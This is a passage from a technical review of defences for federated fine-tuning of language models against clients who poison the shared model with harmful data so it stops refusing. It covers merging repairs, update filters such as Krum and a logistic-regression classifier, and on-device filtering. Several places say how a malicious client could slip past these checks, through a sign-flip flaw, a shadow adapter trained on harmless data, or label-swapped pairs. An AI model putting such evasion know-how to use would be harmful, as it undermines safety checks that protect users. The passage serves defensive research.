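If ρ is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, the method replaces ΔW with

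αΔW + (1 − α)ΔW_safe,

where ΔW_safe comes from a copy of the aligned model with extra training on up to 2,500 safety examples. The best values of α were between 0.6 and 0.9, so the repaired layers kept most of what they had learned. In the main experiments, the method changed 28 or 29 of 64 layers in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models.

Djuhera and colleagues got better results in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when they chose layers by cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the change, than by Euclidean distance, which does not. With Euclidean distance, accuracy on school mathematics was 42.1% instead of 78.5%, and the rate of harmful replies was 17.4% instead of 8.8%.

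However, the test gives an update and its exact opposite the same score, because reversing the sign of ΔW also reverses the sign of CΔW and leaves ρ unchanged. Suppose that V is the single column (1, 0). The updates (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both score 1, although the first repeats the alignment change and the second undoes it. An update of (0, 1), which does neither, would fail the test. Djuhera and colleagues write that the method also detects updates opposed to the safety direction, but the formula cannot do this. The flaw may matter little for harmless fine-tuning, where there is no reason to expect an exact reversal of the alignment change, but a malicious client could exploit it.

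### Averaging with the model from before fine-tuning

Farn and colleagues use a simpler method that needs no safety data and no unaligned model. They average the aligned model θ₀ with its fine-tuned version θ₁:

θ = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁ = θ₀ + λ(θ₁ − θ₀).

As the second form shows, this just shrinks the fine-tuning update. If damage to refusals grows with the square of the distance moved, as in Guo and colleagues' approximation, λ = 0.7 keeps 70% of the update but only 49% of the damage. That would explain how the method can restore safety without losing as much task performance.

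The experiments used LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each fine-tuned with three random seeds on reasoning, medical conversations, programming or tool use. Averaging often brought attack success on AdvBench close to the aligned model's level while maintaining or improving task performance. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to restrain training, usually did not restore safety. For the main comparison, Farn and colleagues chose λ by task performance, without using the safety tests.

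Djuhera and colleagues compared SafeMERGE with their own version of this average. Each cell below gives task accuracy, then the share of harmful replies to DirectHarm, a list of plain harmful requests. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and PubMedQA of questions about biomedical research.

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Before-and-after average | SafeMERGE |
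|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 22.7% / 5.0% | 27.4% / 27.8% | 25.9% / 9.5% | 27.0% / 7.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, PubMedQA | 55.2% / 5.0% | 72.6% / 12.5% | 64.5% / 8.1% | 72.2% / 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GSM8K | 73.8% / 11.3% | 78.2% / 28.3% | 77.1% / 13.5% | 78.5% / 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PubMedQA | 74.4% / 11.3% | 78.8% / 23.5% | 77.4% / 14.2% | 79.0% / 9.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 58.4% / 18.2% | 70.1% / 25.3% | 69.3% / 17.4% | 72.9% / 8.2% |
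| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, PubMedQA | 73.6% / 18.2% | 79.6% / 26.0% | 78.5% / 17.6% | 80.3% / 8.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 54.6% / 14.2% | 77.0% / 22.1% | 65.7% / 17.7% | 78.4% / 10.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, PubMedQA | 73.2% / 14.2% | 78.8% / 20.2% | 77.6% / 14.9% | 79.5% / 11.1% |

SafeMERGE had higher task accuracy than Farn and colleagues' method in all eight comparisons and fewer harmful replies in seven, with one tie. But the comparison is not quite fair to that method. The formula Djuhera and colleagues give for their version of it adds half of the aligned model to the whole fine-tuned model. The coefficients therefore sum to 1.5, which would make most parameters about 50% too large if the formula were applied literally. The merged models scored almost normally on general tests, so the runs probably used a different weighting, but it is unclear which.

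SafeMERGE also used safety examples, unlike the average, so SafeInstruct, which mixes 2,500 examples from the same safety collection into fine-tuning, is a fairer comparison. SafeMERGE again had fewer harmful replies in seven of the eight comparisons and tied in the other, though the gaps were smaller. For Llama-3.1 on GSM8K, for example, 8.8% of replies were harmful with SafeMERGE and 12.5% with SafeInstruct. In Roy and colleagues' tests on LLaMA-3 8B, 11.8% of replies were toxic with SafeMERGE and 8.3% with AlignMerge.

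The merging rule also mattered. When Djuhera and colleagues used TIES within SafeMERGE, Qwen-2.5's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.4% to 56.7%, close to its level before fine-tuning, and harmful replies rose from 10.1% to 15.5%. Linear merging, the rule closest to FedAvg, was the most reliable.

### Using these methods in every round

A server could apply all three methods to the average update without seeing any client's data. They differ mainly in what else the server would need.

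| Method | What the server would need |
|---|---|
| Before-and-after average | The aligned starting model |
| SafeMERGE | The aligned model, its unaligned base version and a safety-tuned copy |
| AlignMerge | The aligned model, safety examples and ordinary text to stand in for the clients' data |

Developers do not always release the unaligned base version of a model. For Qwen-2, Djuhera and colleagues used a safety-tuned model instead to define the alignment directions and got mostly the same results. SafeMERGE's calculations are light enough to run without a graphics card, so checking every round would take little computation once the server had its reference models.

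The choice of which model to average with matters more in federated training than in a single merge. Averaging each new global model with the previous one only slows training, and the damage can still accumulate. Averaging with the original aligned model limits the total change. Suppose that the clients' average update is the same vector u in every round. After 100 rounds of FedAvg, the model has moved by 100u. If the server instead keeps 90% of the total change after every round, the model never moves more than 9u from the start. Real updates would change as the model moved, and averaging this heavily with the original model might also stop the model from learning the clients' task.

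The layer check has the same problem if the server tests each round's update separately, because many small changes could each pass but add up to a large one. Testing the total change since the start would avoid this. The published thresholds come from models that had finished training, so the server would have to choose new ones for the early rounds.

Roy et al. propose using AlignMerge in federated fine-tuning and tracking ‖P(θ − θ₀)‖, the distance the model has moved in safety-sensitive directions, as a warning sign, but they did not test repeated merging. Their method also relies on approximations that hold only near the starting model, and a long federated run could move far from it. Djuhera et al. and Farn et al. likewise repaired single models fine-tuned centrally on harmless data, so none of these experiments shows how the methods would perform against malicious clients.

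Averaging the models from before and after fine-tuning would be the easiest method to test against an attack. Researchers who had saved the starting and final models from an attacked federation could average them at several values of λ, then measure refusals and task accuracy without any new training. Because averaging shrinks the honest and malicious contributions equally, it would help only if refusals recovered faster than task accuracy fell.

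## Tests of filtering updates at the server

If a server receives each client's update separately, it can try to recognise harmful updates and exclude them from the average. Secure aggregation would prevent this by hiding the separate updates. Researchers have tested two kinds of filter against attacks on refusals. Robust aggregation rules, which compare the clients' updates with one another, mostly failed. A classifier trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless updates did much better, though under conditions that favoured it.

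### How robust rules choose updates

Median, which keeps only the middle value of each parameter, protects against extreme values as long as most clients in the round are honest and their values lie close together. But a client that trains on harmful data doesn't need to send extreme values. Suppose the honest values of a parameter are spread symmetrically around zero, and the malicious values have the same spread but are shifted by a small amount δ. If a share m of the clients is malicious, the average moves by mδ and the median by about the same amount, so Median offers no more protection than FedAvg in this case.

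Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, introduced Krum, which looks for the update with the closest neighbours. With n updates, of which at most f are malicious, it gives update i the score

s(i) = Σⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²,

where the sum covers only the n − f − 2 updates nearest to Δᵢ. The update with the lowest score becomes the global update, and the server discards the rest. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

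The proof that Krum works assumes that honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, which is not true when clients hold heterogeneous data. It also requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of updates and f is the number of malicious clients, so the proof covers at most three malicious clients among ten. Ye et al. and Tao et al. both drew three clients per round. With three updates f must be zero, so the guarantee did not cover any round with a malicious client.

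DnC uses singular value decomposition to find the direction in which the updates differ most. It removes a preset number of updates that lie far out along that direction and averages the others. This works if the malicious clients cause the largest differences. If the honest clients' updates differ more from one another, DnC may remove some of those instead.

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) proposed FoolsGold as a defence against an attacker who controls several clients. It makes the opposite assumption to Krum, that clients with a common goal send unusually similar updates, so the server gives such clients less weight. The server does not need to know how many clients are malicious, and honest clients need not be in the majority. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) describes a "pardoning" step that reduces the number of honest clients penalised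 by mistake. FoolsGold can still penalise honest clients with very similar data, and it can miss a malicious client that acts alone, because no accomplice is sending similar updates.

*An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) introduced clipped clustering. The server first shrinks any update longer than the median length of all updates so far. It then compares the directions of the updates, merges the most similar ones until two groups remain, and averages the larger group. The method works only if honest clients are in the majority and their updates resemble one another more than they resemble the malicious ones.

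These rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody attacks. In image-recognition tests on the CIFAR-10 dataset, with 20 clients holding very uneven data, plain averaging reached 63.35% accuracy, clipped clustering 62.52%, Median 57.62% and Krum 27.09%. Krum probably did worst because it selects a single client's update, which poorly represents 20 clients with different kinds of images.

In another attack from the same tests, a quarter of the clients trained normally on wrongly labelled images, which resembles training on harmful answers. With evenly split data, accuracy was 69.45% under plain averaging, 77.94% under Median and only 63.07% under clipped clustering, which had been the most reliable rule against cruder attacks such as sending random noise.

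### Robust rules on chat logs

Ye and colleagues tested six robust rules in the ten-client federations described earlier, with three malicious clients. These are the MD-Judge scores for four of the rules:

| Honest data | Malicious data | No attack | FedAvg | Median | Krum | DnC | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 66.15 | 25.96 | 23.85 | 27.88 | 25.38 | 25.00 |
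| LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | 66.15 | 11.35 | 13.65 | 16.73 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 43.27 | 12.31 | 10.58 | 9.42 | 7.12 | 10.96 |
| WildChat | MaliciousGen | 43.27 | 5.78 | 10.19 | 7.89 | 9.04 | 6.35 |

No rule recovered more than about an eighth of the points lost to the attack, and several scores were lower than under FedAvg. According to the abstract, existing defences improved safety by at most 4 points, but the tables show larger gains. Krum added 5.38 points on MD-Judge in one federation, and DnC added 15 on Rule in another. Even with these gains, the models were far less safe than without an attack.

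Larger federations fared no better. With 100 clients, Krum raised the MD-Judge score only from 9.42 to 14.04, and DnC raised it to 15.19.

Tao and colleagues tested seven robust aggregation rules on Llama3.1-8B, and none scored above 21. On Qwen2.5-7B, Multi-Krum's MD-Judge score was 15 to 30 points higher than FedAvg's, depending on the data, but still 34 to 40 points below that of the federations without an attack. The near-total failure in Ye and colleagues' tests therefore does not hold for every model.

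FoolsGold's results on Qwen were inconsistent. With LMSYS-Chat as the honest data, it raised the score from 44.23 to 60.96 against BeaverTails but lowered it from 31.35 to 23.85 against MaliciousGen. This counts somewhat against the earlier suggestion that MaliciousGen did more damage because it made malicious updates more alike, since FoolsGold should then have worked better against it.

### Robust rules on medical and mathematical data

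Li and colleagues tested four robust rules in their Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct federations, where three of the fifteen clients were malicious. One was GeoMed, which finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The table shows attack success rates on AdvBench after 20 rounds, grouped by the data the honest clients held.

| Rule | Medical questions | Mathematics | Six clients with each |
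|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 83.5% | 49.5% | 77.5% |
| Median | 84.5% | 40.5% | 80.0% |
| GeoMed | 83.5% | 46.5% | 76.0% |
| DnC | 1.0% | 85.5% | 82.5% |
| Clipped clustering | 0.0% | 3.0% | 81.0% |

Median and GeoMed hardly helped in this test, even though 80% of the updates in every round were honest. Their failure therefore cannot be due to some rounds selecting too many malicious clients by chance.

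Clipped clustering stopped the attack when the honest clients all trained on the same subject, and it reduced accuracy only slightly. In the medical federation, accuracy on medical questions was 63.7%, compared with 64.5% under FedAvg. In the mathematics federation, the filter also preserved most of the model's medical knowledge, with 53.0% accuracy on medical questions compared with 26.2% without the filter. The malicious clients, rather than the training on mathematics, therefore probably caused most of the loss seen without the filter.

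Clipped clustering probably fails on mixed data because it groups the malicious updates with some of the honest ones. The rule merges clusters until two groups are left, and the server keeps the larger. Suppose that six medical, six mathematical and three malicious updates each form a cluster. If the medical and mathematical updates resemble each other more than either resembles the malicious ones, their clusters merge, and the server keeps all twelve honest updates and drops the malicious ones. Otherwise, the malicious cluster merges with one of the honest clusters, and the server keeps those nine updates and discards the other six honest ones. The malicious share of the average then rises from 20% to 33%.

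DnC failed even when every honest client held mathematics problems, so heterogeneous data cannot explain all the failures. Attack success in that federation reached 85.5% under DnC, compared with 49.5% under FedAvg, although DnC stopped the attack in the medical federation. The largest differences in the mathematics federation may have been between honest clients, which could have led DnC to remove some of them. However, removing three honest clients in every round would raise the malicious share only from 20% to 25%, which seems too little to explain the gap.

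Poor replies, already suggested as a reason for the low rate under FedAvg, may explain some of the difference. Under DnC, the model from the mathematics federation still answered 42.4% of medical questions correctly, so more of its harmful answers may have been coherent. Li and colleagues do not report which updates DnC removed, although that would be the most direct evidence.

DnC's success on medical data is compatible with its failure in Ye and colleagues' study because the test conditions differed. In the medical test, DnC compared 15 updates in each round instead of three, and each update came from 50 local steps at a high learning rate instead of ten at a low one. More training per round may make harmful updates easier to distinguish, but neither study varied the number of steps.

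### A classifier for updates

Tao and colleagues propose Safe-FedLLM, a defence that uses a classifier rather than comparing clients with one another. They trained the classifier before the federation began, on updates from simulated clients whose data was known to be harmless or harmful.

The classifier uses only the B matrices of the LoRA adapters in the model's first layer. It takes the change in these matrices since the start of local training, lists the values as one long vector, and scales the vector to length 1. This gives x, from which it calculates

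s = σ(aᵀx + c).

The function σ again keeps s between 0 and 1. Training sets the vector a and the number c so that s is close to 1 for harmful updates and close to 0 for harmless ones. This is logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. Scaling the update vector makes s depend only on the update's direction.

The server turns these scores into a trust weight wₖ for each client k and computes the next global model as

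θ(t+1) = θ(t) + Σₖ [Nₖwₖ / Σⱼ Nⱼwⱼ] Δₖ,

where Nₖ is the number of examples the client holds and Δₖ is its update. If all the trust weights are equal, this is FedAvg. If three clients have the same number of examples and weights of 1, 1 and 0.1, the third supplies about 5% of the average instead of a third.

Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, so three clients with weights of 0.01 would still supply a third each. To prevent this, the server skips the round and keeps the old model if the mean weight is below 0.2.

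Tao and colleagues tested three ways of setting the weights.

The step version scores the update after each of the client's ten local steps and counts a step as malicious if s is at least 0.8. The weight is α/(α + β), where α is the client's running total of steps judged harmless and β its total of steps judged malicious. Each time the client takes part, the old totals shrink by 5%, so recent behaviour counts for more.

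The client version scores only the finished update. It converts the score into a weight with an S-shaped function and averages the weights over all the rounds in which the client took part. A score of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.94, and a score of 0.5 gives 0.63. Even a score of 1 gives 0.13, so this version never fully excludes a client. If three of ten clients were malicious and the classifier made no mistakes, the malicious clients would supply about 7% of the average, down from 30%.

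In the shadow version, each client also trains a second adapter, which is left out of the average and only produces updates for the classifier. If the classifier flags a share ρ of the shadow adapter's steps as malicious, the weight is (1 − ρ)⁷. One flagged step out of ten reduces the weight to 0.48, and three reduce it to 0.08.

### Results with three malicious clients in ten

The table shows MD-Judge scores for the three versions and two robust rules. "LMSYS" stands for LMSYS-Chat.

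| Model, honest data | Malicious data | No attack | FedAvg | Multi-Krum | FoolsGold | Step | Client | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LMSYS | BeaverTails | 75.77 | 14.81 | 20.58 | 18.08 | 76.35 | 65.96 | 77.12 |
| Llama, WildChat | BeaverTails | 53.85 | 7.88 | 4.42 | 7.69 | 52.50 | 54.81 | 51.35 |
| Llama, LMSYS | MaliciousGen | 75.77 | 12.31 | 15.38 | 12.31 | 74.42 | 78.08 | 79.04 |
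| Llama, WildChat | MaliciousGen | 52.69 | 5.77 | 5.01 | 5.96 | 52.50 | 55.77 | 51.35 |
| Qwen, LMSYS | BeaverTails | 96.15 | 44.23 | 59.04 | 60.96 | 58.46 | 56.73 | 96.92 |
| Qwen, WildChat | BeaverTails | 95.00 | 37.69 | 60.96 | 57.88 | 72.12 | 75.77 | 95.96 |
| Qwen, LMSYS | MaliciousGen | 96.73 | 31.35 | 60.58 | 23.85 | 92.12 | 73.27 | 96.35 |
| Qwen, WildChat | MaliciousGen | 95.77 | 26.35 | 56.15 | 40.77 | 95.38 | 95.77 | 96.35 |

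In all eight federations, the shadow version scored within four points of the score without an attack. The step and client versions did nearly as well on Llama, except for one score from the client version that was about ten points short. They were much less reliable on Qwen. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, both scored slightly below Multi-Krum and FoolsGold, which need no labelled examples.

Most of the defended models were about as helpful as the undefended ones. One exception was the step version on Llama with WildChat and BeaverTails, which scored 3.02 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.17 for the federation without an attack. The score stayed near 3 when Tao and colleagues changed the malicious share, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The shadow version added little training time but doubled graphics memory use from 20.62 to 41.24 gigabytes, which would be a serious burden for a phone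 or a small clinic.

The shadow version also worked when half of the clients were malicious, at least with LMSYS-Chat, where Llama scored 75.38 against BeaverTails. With WildChat, its score fell to 41.54, although the classifier caught more than 99% of the malicious steps. This is probably because the model had only five honest clients to learn refusals from instead of ten, which even a perfect filter could not change.

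At a 30% malicious share, the client version caught every malicious update to Llama and wrongly flagged 2.5% to 7.5% of honest updates. The shadow version made no errors. These rates are based on few observations. The client version's percentages are consistent with 20 malicious and 40 honest updates per federation, which 20 rounds with three clients each would produce. If the rates do come from 20 rounds, they cover only the first fifth of training.

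### Why the classifier becomes less reliable

Tao and colleagues trained the classifier on updates from the first ten rounds of simulated federations and never changed it afterwards. As the global model learns, the same data produce different updates, and the learning rate also falls during training. Later updates therefore look less and less like the ones the classifier was trained on, and its precision, the share of flagged updates that are malicious, declined steadily in both the step and client versions.

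For this reason, both versions stop updating the trust weights after round 20 and use the last values for the remaining 80 rounds. In a federation of ten clients with three drawn per round, each client takes part about six times in the first 20 rounds, which is usually enough to give it a stable weight. In a federation of phones, most clients would first appear after round 20 and have no weight to freeze. Freezing also assumes that clients do not change, so a client that acquired harmful data in round 30 would keep its round-20 weight.

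The shadow version does not need to freeze its weights, because the shadow adapter stays separate from the changing global model and trains at a constant learning rate. Its updates therefore remain similar to those the classifier learned from.

Tao and colleagues name two further limits. A classifier trained for one base model may work poorly on another, so each new model needs its own classifier. The clients' adapters must also start from the same random values as the adapters used to train the classifier. At the start of training, the gradient for B is the gradient for the full weight matrix multiplied by Aᵀ, so the same data change B differently when A differs. The second limit seems manageable, since the server normally sends every client the same starting adapter.

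### Can a server tell harmful updates apart?

Ye and colleagues compared malicious and honest updates in a federation of ten clients, with two clients for each of three harmless and two harmful datasets. They measured how similar the directions of all ten updates were at round 100 and saw no clusters. Krum gave a weight of zero to two honest clients, and all four rules they examined kept some malicious clients. However, Tao and colleagues report that harmful and harmless updates are clearly separable.

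Both findings can be true, because comparing updates with one another is much harder than measuring them along a known direction. Suppose every update has length 1. Harmful training moves an update by 0.05 along some direction v, harmless training moves it by 0.05 in the opposite direction, and the rest is independent noise. Two updates from the same group then have an average cosine similarity of 0.0025, and two from different groups have −0.0025. The first-layer B matrices in the Llama model contain roughly 41,000 numbers, judging by the total size of the adapters. With that many dimensions, chance changes a cosine similarity by about 0.005, which hides the difference between the groups.

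Given v, the server can measure each update along that direction alone. The two groups then lie at 0.05 and −0.05, while the noise is still about 0.005, so they hardly overlap. The classifier can find v because it has labelled examples, whereas robust rules must infer which differences matter from a handful of unlabelled updates.

The plot that Tao and colleagues use to illustrate separability is weaker evidence than it looks, because they made it partly with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find the view that best separates the groups. When the data have far more dimensions than examples, this method can separate even randomly labelled groups. The detection rates are better evidence because they were measured on updates produced from examples that were not in the classifier's training data.

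Timing may also explain part of the disagreement. Ye and colleagues looked at round 100, while the classifier was trained on updates from the first ten rounds and became less precise later. Harmful updates may be more distinctive early, before the model has learned the harmful answers. Running a labelled classifier on the updates from Ye and colleagues' final round would test this.

### Unfamiliar data and uncooperative clients

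Tao and colleagues report no test of the classifier on a harmful dataset that was not used to train it. Its training examples came from the same four datasets as the data in the test federations: LMSYS-Chat, WildChat, BeaverTails and MaliciousGen. Tao and colleagues excluded the examples that the test clients would use, which rules out simple memorisation, but the style and topics were the same in training and testing.

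The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise those datasets instead of harm in general. Two simple experiments would help to settle this. The first is to train the classifier with BeaverTails as the only harmful data and test it on MaliciousGen. BeaverTails also contains many safe answers, so the second is to give these to an honest client. If the classifier flagged that client, it would be reacting to the dataset's style. It is also unknown how the classifier would treat honest clients with medical or legal records, since all the harmless examples came from chat logs.

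A filter that needed no labelled examples would avoid this problem. In *FedLNS*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) propose one based on changes in the normalisation layers. However, they tested it against corrupted training text and measured how well the models predicted words, not whether they refused harmful requests.

A more basic weakness of the shadow version is that it relies on malicious clients to cooperate. Each client trains its own shadow adapter on data the server cannot see. In the simulations, malicious clients trained their shadows on the same harmful data as their main adapters. An attacker has no reason to do so, and the server would fully trust a shadow trained on harmless data. The near-perfect scores in the table therefore apply only to attackers who follow the defence's instructions, or to honest clients who do not know that their data are harmful.

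The step version also depends on the client, because in ordinary federated training the server receives only the finished update. The client would have to send the intermediate updates or score them itself. Only the client version works entirely from what the server already receives, so its scores, which range from 56.73 to 95.77 on Qwen, are the most realistic estimate of how well the classifier would work against a deliberate attack.

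Even that estimate assumes the attacker makes no effort to hide. *Ghost in the Cloud*, an ICLR 2026 conference paper, reports that a single malicious participant could compromise a model's safety alignment and still pass existing server checks.

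## Tests of prevention and repair

A federation can remove harmful examples before clients train on them, or the server can retrain the global model after averaging. Neither measure requires the server to recognise harmful updates, or even to see any single client's update. Retraining depends only on the server, but filtering only works if clients run the filter, so it can prevent unintended damage but not a deliberate attack.

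### Filtering examples on the device

Zhu and colleagues tested a filter called FedDetox in their federation with unintended harmful data. Each client runs a small classifier on its own examples before training. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, would be too large for a phone, so Zhu and colleagues trained MobileBERT, a model with 25 million parameters, to imitate it. This is known as distillation. The small model learns by minimising

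αT² KL(p_small ‖ p_large) + (1 − α) CE(y, p_small).

The first term measures how far the small model's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe" are from Llama Guard's, after a temperature T has made both less extreme. The second is the small model's error on the correct label y, and α sets the balance between the two. Training on probabilities gives the small model information about which examples Llama Guard classified with low confidence, which plain labels would not. The training set had over 14,000 examples, 40% of them harmful. Where Llama Guard missed a harmful example, Zhu and colleagues marked it as unsafe.

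During federated training, the client passes each prompt through the classifier. If the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold, the client rewrites the preference pair to teach the model to refuse, making a standard refusal the preferred reply and the harmful reply the rejected one.

With this filter, attack success on AdvBench was 14.0% after training, compared with 30.8% without a filter and 10.8% before training. When clients only discarded the flagged examples, attack success was 25.6%. Training with the rewritten pairs also lowered attack success under TAP, the automated rewording attack, from the starting model's 67.0% to 61.0%. The model still complied with 94.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, so it was not refusing everything.

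The filter only partly protected the model's other abilities:

| Test | Before training | Harmless pairs only | No filter | FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.9% | 45.8% | 33.9% | 38.9% |
| MMLU | 59.6% | 60.0% | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| GSM8K | 60.7% | 56.8% | 53.5% | 55.4% |

On TruthfulQA, FedDetox recovered 5 of the 11.9 points lost to the harmful data. On GSM8K, most of the 5.3-point drop from the starting score also occurred with harmless pairs, so the filter did not cause that part. The table lists the starting model as "Qwen2.5-1.5B", without "Instruct", so these scores may come from the unaligned base version. If so, they do not measure the loss for the model whose safety scores appear above.

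The classifier checks only the prompt, so a pair with swapped labels but an ordinary prompt would pass the filter. This may explain the poor recovery on TruthfulQA. Zhu and colleagues say their method is highly precise and requires negligible computation, but they don't report the classifier's error rate or its running time on a phone.

### Removing harm or adding refusals

In the linear model of refusals, discarding harmful examples only reduces m, the pull towards compliance. Replacing them with refusals also increases c, the pull towards refusal. If a filter catches 75% of the harmful examples and a refusal pulls as strongly as a harmful answer, the refusal rate settles at 75% with replacement. If the clients instead discard the flagged examples and have no refusals in their other data, the refusal rate still declines towards zero, but more slowly than without the filter.

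Discarding also leaves less training data, which should limit the damage, but it protected the model less than replacement did. The refusals therefore probably account for most of FedDetox's benefit.

Clients can add refusals to their training data without a filter. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* notes that research on federated alignment usually assumes clients do some safety training, and 15 examples per client were enough in its own federation. In centralised training, the SafeTune method similarly mixes a few safety examples into the user's data, according to *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. A server could send such examples to every client, but a malicious client could ignore them.

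### A filter that missed almost everything

Llama Guard can fail badly when the harmful data differ from what it was built to detect. Noh and Baek (2025) used the full Llama Guard 3 as a client-side filter in *Responsible Federated LLMs via Safety Filtering and Constitutional AI*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in a federation of 20 clients, each with 1,000 examples from SQuARe, a benchmark of sensitive questions. The reply was unacceptable in 30% of the examples. The server selected five clients in each of 50 rounds, and each selected client trained for 25 local steps.

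Without further training, Llama Guard 3 caught 0.5% of the unacceptable replies, or about 30 out of 6,000. Noh and Baek count a broad range of replies as harmful, including one that strongly recommends a company's shares without mentioning the risks. A general safety classifier is unlikely to flag a reply like that.

After fine-tuning on 20,000 labelled examples from SQuARe, the classifier caught 73.7% of the unacceptable replies, but only 56.7% of the replies it flagged were unacceptable. At those rates, clients filtering all 20,000 training examples would discard about 4,400 unacceptable replies and 3,400 acceptable ones. About 13% of the remaining data would be unacceptable.

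In FedDetox, MobileBERT learned from the same Llama Guard 3, so it may miss similar harmful examples wherever Zhu and colleagues did not correct the labels. Llama Guard 3 also needs much more computing power than MobileBERT. It took about a minute to check 1,000 examples on an A100, a data-centre graphics card that a hospital might have but a phone does not.

### Repair in every round

Noh and Baek also repaired the global model on the server after each round, using constitutional AI. In this method, a model answers a question, criticises its answer against written principles, and revises it. Training on the revised answers then makes the model more likely to follow the principles in its first answer.

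A full pass through the revised answers took 80 minutes on four A100 cards, so the server ran only 50 training steps per round, which took 3.2 minutes. Over 50 rounds, this added about 160 minutes to the 140 minutes of federated training.

| Model | AdvBench, harmless replies | HHH, safer option chosen | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 99.6% | 60.0% | 6.8 |
| Federated training | 72.5% | 49.3% | 2.7 |
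| With filter | 81.2% | 51.8% | 2.4 |
| With constitutional AI | 96.2% | 57.3% | 5.8 |
| With both | 96.3% | 63.7% | 6.1 |

In HHH, the model chooses the safer of two options, so a score of 50% is no better than guessing. The results were similar with SCAFFOLD, an alternative to FedAvg that corrects for client drift.

Constitutional AI improved the AdvBench score by 23.7 points, while the filter alone improved it by 8.7. Adding the filter to constitutional AI made almost no difference to the score. As in FedDetox, training on examples of good behaviour helped more than removing bad ones.

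However, federated training severely damaged the model's general ability, with MT-Bench falling from 6.8 to 2.7. The AdvBench score came from string matching, which could have counted garbled replies as harmful, so part of the fall in safety and part of the recovery may reflect the general quality of the replies. A federation trained only on the acceptable examples would have helped separate changes in safety from changes in quality, but Noh and Baek report no such run.

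They also claim that the shortened repair saved 96% of the computation "while preserving safety performance". They acknowledge in their limitations section that they never ran the standard version, which would have repaired every client's model with a full pass in every round. Their results therefore show that 50 steps per round worked well, but not how much shortening the repair reduced safety.

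### Repair after the last round

Ye and colleagues repaired the model only once, at the end of federated training. The server fine-tuned the attacked model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples. These included both ordinary instructions with helpful answers and harmful requests with safe replies. Ye and colleagues compared three sources for the examples: an existing dataset, another language model, and the attacked model itself.

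To generate training examples, the researchers asked a model for questions that a malicious user might ask. They then gave the model each question, followed by a warning that the question was dangerous and a request for a safe response. Each training pair left out the warning, so the repaired model learned to respond safely without it.

Each cell below gives the MD-Judge score followed by the MT-Bench score.

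| Honest data | Malicious data | No repair | Existing data | Another model | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat | BeaverTails | 25.96 / 4.14 | 44.23 / 4.11 | 84.23 / 4.23 | 72.88 / 3.73 |
| LMSYS-Chat | MaliciousGen | 11.35 / 4.19 | 34.32 / 4.19 | 83.08 / 4.18 | 72.69 / 3.89 |
| WildChat | BeaverTails | 12.31 / 4.54 | 17.50 / 4.85 | 82.12 / 4.33 | 57.69 / 4.39 |
| WildChat | MaliciousGen | 5.78 / 4.40 | 13.27 / 4.61 | 72.50 / 4.13 | 62.12 / 4.33 |
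| WildChat | No malicious clients | 43.27 / 4.75 | 41.35 / 4.89 | 74.62 / 4.24 | 69.62 / 4.65 |

When the repair used examples from another model, the attack made little difference to the final score. Two attacked federations using WildChat scored 82.12 and 72.50, compared with 74.62 for the unattacked one. The aggregation rule also made little difference. When Ye and colleagues applied the same repair after FedAvg and six robust rules, all seven models scored between 82 and 88. With 100 clients, the repaired model scored 82.12.

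The attacked model could also help repair itself. When warned, it still produced enough safe replies to raise its MD-Judge score by 45 to 61 points. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that models can retain the ability to refuse after they stop using it. Repair with fewer than 500 steps also helped. In tests with 100 to 500 steps, the lowest score for the federation with WildChat and BeaverTails was 41.73, which was 29 points above the score without repair.

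### Why existing data did worst

In the federation without malicious clients, repair with existing data changed the MD-Judge score from 43.27 to 41.35, while repair with examples from another model raised it to 74.62. The model evidently learned little from the existing data that would raise its MD-Judge score, even when there was no attack to undo.

The replies may be one reason, since an explicit warning before each one probably produced mostly clear refusals with similar openings. People who write or select safe answers for a public dataset may instead discuss the subject carefully, which gives a weaker signal to refuse. The share of safety examples may also have differed, but Ye and colleagues do not name the existing dataset or give its share.

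The generated questions probably resemble the AdvBench requests used to test the repair, because they came from a prompt about malicious users seeking dangerous information. This similarity might also give the generated examples an advantage that would shrink on tests of subtler harm.

An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the existing dataset's questions and having another model write new replies. If the score rose to about 80, the replies would be the main cause. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) also concludes, from centralised training, that the choice of dataset affects the outcome of realignment.

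### The cost to other abilities

Li and colleagues describe repair as additional training on the server, but in their staged experiment they simulated it with three clients that held only safety data and were the only clients to train in the last few rounds. The data came from CAI-Conversation-Harmless, a set of machine-written conversations made for constitutional AI.

Attack success fell below 10% on both AdvBench and JailbreakBench. Li and colleagues describe this as roughly the level before the attack, although all the models had started below 4%. LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct lost up to 3% of its accuracy on medical questions and 20% on mathematics during the repair.

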